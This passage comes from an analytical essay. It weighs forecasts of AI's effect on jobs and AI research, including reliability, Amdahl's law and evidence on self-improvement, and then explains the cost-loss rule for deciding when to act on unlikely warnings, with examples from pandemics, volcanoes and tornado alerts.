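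Reliability is another obstacle. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test may succeed every time on seven tasks in ten, so a company can hand over those seven. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on every task, so the company can't safely hand over any. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that most tests don't distinguish these two cases. His team found that across models released by three leading companies over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters most for long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step process without error only about 60% of the time.

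Even perfect coding would not replace a software engineer, Narayanan argues, because writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what the company delivers. A rule from computing called *Amdahl's law* shows how much this matters. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast,

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

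If AI speeds up only the coding, and coding is a third of the job, the whole job becomes at most 1.5 times as fast, however fast the coding gets. If AI could speed up 90% of the job a hundredfold, the whole job would become about nine times as fast. Shumer and Narayanan disagree largely about how much of the job AI can speed up, and how quickly that share is rising.

Kahn's argument about GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks, is weaker. The best models of early 2026 matched human experts overall on the test. Kahn replies that its automatic grader agreed with the human experts only 66% of the time, so a company that relied on such a grader might accept bad work in a third of cases. But the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so the grader was nearly as consistent as they were, and companies already work with professionals who disagree. The low agreement does mean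 that the headline scores could be too high or too low.

The weakest point of "AI as Normal Technology" is that it is hard to test early. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people shouldn't adopt their view because a model disappoints or reject it because of a breakthrough. This fits their theory, which is about what happens after a model exists, but it leaves figures on jobs and output as the main test, and those arrive late. Electricity may also be too slow a precedent, since AI runs on computers and phones that people already own. The revenue of the three leading American AI developers grew nearly fivefold in 2025, which seems inconsistent with a forty-year delay. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* includes a sceptic's reply that such growth is compatible with an investment bubble or useful but narrow products.

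The evidence on employment up to late 2026 favours Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI has had little visible effect on jobs. They examined companies that had blamed layoffs on AI and found that every one was under financial pressure. The number of translators has stayed more or less stable, even though nearly a decade ago AI could already translate almost as well as they could.

Kahn also reports the common objection that every earlier technology created more jobs than it destroyed in the long run. Shumer answers that displaced workers used to move to tasks machines couldn't do, and that AI is improving at those tasks too. The historical record can't refute this argument, because no earlier machine was so general, but the job figures don't support it yet either.

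### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The case for gradual change is weakest if AI can speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that their argument held even if AI improved itself. Narayanan was more cautious in his 2026 talk, saying the framework was right "unless and until" there was a break with the past, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still thought no laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work.

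Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading AI developers thought machines were starting to accelerate their own evolution. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of *recursive self-improvement* by 2028 at 60%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*. The phrase means AI improving the AI that comes after it, but people use it for very different things. At one extreme, a program tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps the ones that work, which computers have done for years. At the other, AI replaces the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas now drive the field.

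People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR found that software developers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they had expected to take 24% less time (METR's summary on 3Blue1Brown). The tools have improved a lot since, so the 19% figure is out of date. But the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to discount reports like Shumer's, including those from staff at AI companies, unless somebody has measured the result.

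A company can use AI heavily without significantly speeding up its AI progress. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% after that, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Yet in October 2026 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

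A month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop new models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

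The two statements can both be true. If progress is getting harder, a laboratory may need a lot of help from AI just to keep improving at its old rate, so AI could be a major factor in the gains without speeding them up. The situation could also have changed within a month. But the October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, because it compared progress with a measured trend and its conclusion did nothing to promote the product.

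In November, the AI Futures Project used METR's rough figures for Anthropic and reached a very different conclusion. Taken literally, a twofold speed-up, 80% of it due to AI, means that AI alone made Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast, or from 1.2 to 2.6 times across METR's range for the overall speed-up. Anthropic may be ahead of Google in this respect. But the 80% was a guess, and a measured "no" at one company and an estimated "yes" at another don't show that the whole field is accelerating.

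AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a direct test of research ability. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues gave an AI agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers on AI, along with thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The papers' original authors judged the two papers the agents wrote and rejected both. The agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and stopped with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent. When their own automatic reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of trying something else.

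Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. The judges also knew that AI had written the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are publicly committed to one side of the argument, but they recruited colleagues who disagreed with them and plan to repeat the test with newer models. MIT Technology Review reports that they used Claude Opus 4.8.

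The test bears on p in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that can be sped up. AI is already very good at the parts of research that a machine can check, such as making a model run faster. If the other parts still need human judgement and take half the time, making the checkable parts a hundred times faster only about doubles the overall pace. Narayanan argued in July that AI was nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. His claim looks weaker since September, when OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though a mathematical proof is also work that others can check.

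### Who gains, and what can be checked?

Shumer has an interest in AI looking powerful, because his company sells AI writing tools and his essay invites readers to follow him on X to find out which model is best. He has also exaggerated before. In 2024 he released what he called the world's top open-source model, but independent researchers couldn't reproduce its results, and he apologised for getting "ahead of himself". These are good reasons to give little weight to his claim that the finished apps are usually perfect, but they have no bearing on METR's measurements, which he didn't make.

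Malik observes that the critics are selling something too, whether a book, a newsletter or a reputation, so what people admit against their own side is more useful. Marcus grants that something has changed in the newest systems, which can sometimes turn a description into a working program. Kahn thinks Shumer is wrong about the timing but still expects AI to transform office work by 2029. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer...*, call the essay irresponsible but accept that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed. The critics largely agree with Shumer that AI's abilities are growing fast, but disagree with him about what will follow.

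His essay makes some testable claims. He was almost certain that if AI "even kind of works" on a task in February, it would do the task nearly perfectly within six months. Reliability has risen slowly, which makes that doubtful as a general rule. His claim that AI could be capable of disrupting office work by the end of 2026 is too vague to score, though AI's results in mathematics and programming have been closer to his expectations than to those of most forecasters. The forecast about entry-level jobs allows up to five years, so the calm job market of 2026 counts against the early part of that range but is little evidence about the rest.

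Shumer's comparison with COVID-19 fails on speed. Ten months after February 2020, the virus had killed more than 1.5 million people and closed schools across most of the world. AI had not changed most people's work on a comparable scale ten months after his essay. He did write that the disorienting period would last two to five years, which is a longer timeline than the analogy suggests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also gave a date, telling the "AI 2027" forecasters that the world in 2027 would look pretty much as it did in 2025. They will have been wrong if AI is taking over whole categories of office work by the end of that year. If companies are still using it mainly to assist the same employees, Shumer's forecast of "one to five years" will have less time left to come true.

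## When is an unlikely warning worth acting on?

A warning can be probably false and still worth acting on, because the decision also depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how much harm it would prevent. Weather forecasters have used a simple rule for weighing these since the early twentieth century, and it works just as well for a household deciding whether to buy extra food. The rule is harder to apply when a precaution would disrupt a whole society, or when the danger is enormous but almost certainly imaginary.

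### The cost-loss rule

Suppose frost may damage an orchard. Protecting the trees costs the grower C whether or not the frost comes, and an unprotected orchard loses L if it does. If the probability of frost is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when p × L is more than C, or

p > C/L

In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson calls C/L the *cost-loss ratio*. He also gives a version for precautions that prevent only part of the loss, in which L is that part.

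Jacob Falkovich spent $100 on a month's supply of food and wipes. At a 10% chance of a serious pandemic, that purchase is worth it if it would prevent more than $1,000 of harm in the pandemic ($100 divided by 0.10). At 3%, it would have to prevent more than $3,333. The harm includes anything the household would pay to avoid, such as weekly trips to crowded shops. The cost is also lower than $100, because people can eat the food later. If they waste only $20 of it, the threshold at a 10% chance falls to $200.

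Many precautions cost little compared with the loss they could prevent. Richardson lists estimated cost-loss ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.02 should protect the trees when the chance of frost is 3%, even though 97 out of 100 such precautions will be unnecessary.

The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, but most people also want to avoid a ruinous loss, so they have reason to act at lower probabilities. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through a month in which each day has a 1 in 30 chance of a damaging freeze and protection costs a tenth of the loss. With a moderately skilful forecast, average losses are lowest when false alarms occur on 8% of harmless days and about half of the freezes are caught. Someone who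 mainly wants to avoid a very bad month should accept false alarms on 23% of harmless days, and would catch about three-quarters of the freezes.

### "A Failure, But Not Of Prediction"

In an April 2020 essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argued that failing to predict the COVID-19 pandemic was a smaller mistake than hearing that it probably wouldn't happen and acting as if it certainly wouldn't. He thought the pandemic had been hard to predict, and he had only begun preparing, half-heartedly, in mid-February. But he argued that even a 10% chance of a pandemic that would wreck the economy and kill hundreds of thousands of people was enough to justify preparing.

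Alexander's evidence that people with the same beliefs can act differently comes from surveys he ran for an online forum about probabilistic reasoning. Many of the forum's frequent users had paid for *cryonics*, which means having their brains frozen after death in case future technology can revive them. On average, the frequent users gave it a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in cryonics gave it 15%. He concludes that the second group treated 15% as "probably not" and didn't consider it further, while the first group thought a 12% chance of eternal life was well worth the price.

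The survey suggests that optimism wasn't why people signed up, but it can't show that those who didn't sign up reasoned badly. The two groups may have differed in how much money they had or how much they wanted to live again, and under the cost-loss rule the right choice depends on how much a person values the outcome.

Alexander thinks doctors made a similar mistake about face masks. For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised the public against wearing them, including during SARS and swine flu, because few good trials showed that they worked. He put the chance that they worked at perhaps 80%, which seemed high enough to justify wearing something as cheap as a piece of cloth. He accepts that doctors have good reason to demand trials in normal times, since common sense has misled them before. When both the danger and the remedy are uncertain, the two probabilities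 multiply, so if there is a 10% chance of a pandemic and an 80% chance that masks help, there is an 8% chance that buying masks now will prove useful.

Alexander praises Kelsey Piper and Zeynep Tufekci for their advice rather than their predictions. Piper thought a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but still told readers to stock up, and Tufekci called for preparation against both Ebola and COVID-19. He says Tufekci would score 50% if this were a game, but that this is the wrong way to judge her.

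In mid-February, nobody knew how much the virus spread before symptoms, so predicting the pandemic was not as easy as one reader claimed. The reader thought the hard part was resisting officials and journalists who denied it. Forecasters could still have given a higher probability than the superforecasters' 3%. But that figure was only the chance of passing 200,000 cases by a particular date, so it is poor evidence of how likely anyone thought a pandemic was.

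This dispute may not matter for a $100 purchase. If the food would prevent $5,000 of harm, it is worth buying whether the probability is 3%, 10% or 45%. But a government deciding whether to close schools needs to know which figure is right. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest for cheap precautions, since better forecasts matter most for expensive ones. He also suggests that the amateurs who prepared early may have thought the pandemic no more likely than the experts did, but acted better on that belief. That is possible, but he has no figures for what either group believed.

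### When acting is expensive for other people

A household that buys food as a precaution pays for it itself, but when a government closes schools to protect older people, much of the harm falls on children. C therefore has to include losses that are hard to value in money and that fall on people who may not benefit.

Putting a price on the harm is just as difficult. Official valuations of a human life range from $2.7 million in New Zealand to $12.5 million in the United States, according to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that closing a volcano to visitors would cost $5 million and save 20 lives if it erupted. The closure would be worthwhile if the chance of eruption were above 9% using the New Zealand value, or above 2% using the American one.

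Ardid and colleagues applied the cost-loss rule to old seismic records from five volcanoes. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they assumed each false alarm costs $0.5 million and one missed eruption in five causes $20 million of losses. A missed eruption then costs $4 million on average, so catching one pays for seven false alarms. They estimate that acting on a computer model's forecasts would have cut total costs by 36%. For Mount Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, they estimate a 90% cut despite 40 false alarms, because closing hiking trails costs little.

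These savings are probably overestimates. The Ontake test covers only one eruption, which Ardid and colleagues chose because it was deadly, and it assumes that officials would have obeyed every alarm. At Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, no harmful eruption occurred during the test, and by the end precautions had cost more than doing nothing would have. An official who had ordered them would have looked foolish by then, even if the policy was sound over a longer period.

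### Pascal's mugging

The cost-loss rule can also lead to absurd actions when the probability is tiny and the possible loss is enormous. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007. A stranger says he will use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him $5. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. Under the rule, you should pay if the loss would exceed $5 trillion, and he can always threaten a larger one.

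One reply is that a threat should become less believable as it grows, because the stranger can name a bigger number just as easily as a smaller one. If the probability falls at least as fast as the harm rises, he gains nothing by exaggerating. Another reply is to ignore all probabilities below some limit, but small risks add up. Someone who ignores a thousand independent dangers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, has about a 10% chance of suffering at least one of them. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

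John Ioannidis asked Nassim Taleb how unlikely a catastrophe must be before he would stop preparing for it. A warning comes closer to Pascal's mugging when the argument for acting depends entirely on how bad the outcome would be, and no evidence could raise or lower the probability. COVID-19 was not a Pascal's mugging, because even 3% is a substantial probability, and people could check it against case counts and the history of past pandemics.

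### Too many warnings

People hear many warnings, and a household that spends $100 responding to each of 50 warnings a year will spend $5,000. Each precaution might pass the cost-loss test on its own, but the household may not be able to afford them all. If it can't, it should start with the precautions that prevent the most expected harm per dollar.

A precaution is more likely to be worth its cost if it helps against several dangers. Suppose a family faces ten independent dangers, each with a 2% chance of happening this year, and a month's food costing $100 would help equally in any of them. The chance of at least one happening is about 18%, so the food is worth buying if it would then prevent at least about $550 of harm. If it helped with only one of the ten, it would have to prevent $5,000.

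### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Too many false alarms may lead people to ignore later warnings, a harm that the simple rule leaves out. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect* and have studied it most closely for American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood warnings, says it is still debatable whether the effect exists.

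The best-known evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, who examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But Simmons and Sutter had no data on whether anyone ignored a warning, so some other difference between the areas might explain the extra deaths.

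Surveys that asked people what they had done have had conflicting results. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) contacted households within a month of a tornado warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. Yet a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were, and 65% of respondents rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. It is hard to see how false alarms could reduce people's trust if people barely notice them, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result.

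*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false tornado alarms and whether people took protective action. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Respondents who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they had protected themselves.

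People may also fail to take shelter because they have nowhere to go. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day in 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many, including people in mobile-home parks without storm shelters, felt they had no safe place to go. We can't know from the interviews whether the people who died had followed it as closely.

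Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms, though only with small stakes. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, had people in Britain play ten rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection against extreme weather. They randomly gave some players forecasts with false alarms in almost half of the rounds. These players later offered less for protection when they received a warning, but the probability stated in the forecast affected offers much more. Players whose forecasts had often missed extreme weather offered more for protection afterwards, whether or not they received a warning.

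The wording of a warning also matters. In Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), students played 100 rounds in which they could pay a fixed cost to avoid the risk of a larger loss. Some saw the probability of the loss, and others saw only a recommendation to pay or to take the risk. False alarms damaged trust in the recommendations more than in the probabilities, as one would expect, since a failed warning counts more against a confident claim than a cautious one. Probabilities were better at persuading players to depart from their usual choice, and recommendations at persuading them to stick with it. Giving players both captured most of the benefits of each.

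False alarms probably do some damage, but the evidence does not justify waiting to warn people about a serious danger until it is nearly certain. A forecaster can protect trust better by stating the probability along with the advice.

### Acting in stages

People rarely have to choose between ignoring a warning and doing everything possible about it. Each precaution has its own cost-loss ratio, so a household can take the cheap ones early and add the expensive ones if the danger grows. These figures are invented, and the harm in each row is what that step would prevent on top of the steps above it:

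| Step | Cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a month's food | $100 | $2,000 | 5% |
| Cancel a trip | $600 | $3,000 | 20% |
| Stop work for a month | $4,000 | $8,000 | 50% |

Officials can issue warnings in stages too. *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan*, a report on a workshop about phone alerts, includes a participant's suggestion that messages intensify from green to yellow to red. Staged warnings suit dangers that build up over time, but not earthquakes.

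People can also decide in advance what would make them take the next step. A commenter on Alexander's essay who worked in risk management at a large bank said that everyone in the department had stocked up on food by early February 2020. They had also agreed on the number of local cases at which the team would start working from home. A number fixed in advance makes it harder to keep raising the bar as cases increase. (This is one anonymous account, so it is an illustration rather than evidence that the method works.)

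In an outbreak, the trigger must come well before the danger point. If cases double every three days and a precaution takes 12 days to have its full effect, cases will double four times before it does. Someone who wants to be protected by the time there are 1,600 local cases must act at 100. The count also has to be reliable. Falkovich noted in February 2020 that legal obstacles were keeping American hospitals from testing for the virus, so nobody knew how many Americans had it. A trigger based only on confirmed cases would have come too late, so it would have been wise to add another, such as the first local case with no known source.

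It can be worth paying to learn more before taking an expensive step. Suppose a government could spend $30 million to prevent a loss of $100 million that has a 20% chance of happening. Spending the money is worthwhile only if the chance is above 30%, so without more information the government should not act, and its expected loss is $20 million. If a study could show for certain whether the danger was real, the government would spend the $30 million only if it was. There is a 20% chance of that, so its expected cost would be $6 million. The study is therefore worth up to $14 million.

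The study is worth less if the danger grows while the government waits. Suppose acting can prevent only half of the loss by the time the results arrive. If the danger is real, the government spends $30 million and still loses $50 million. Its average cost is $16 million, so the study is worth at most $4 million. If acting after the delay could prevent less than $30 million of harm, the study would be worth nothing, because acting would cost more than it saved even if the danger were real.
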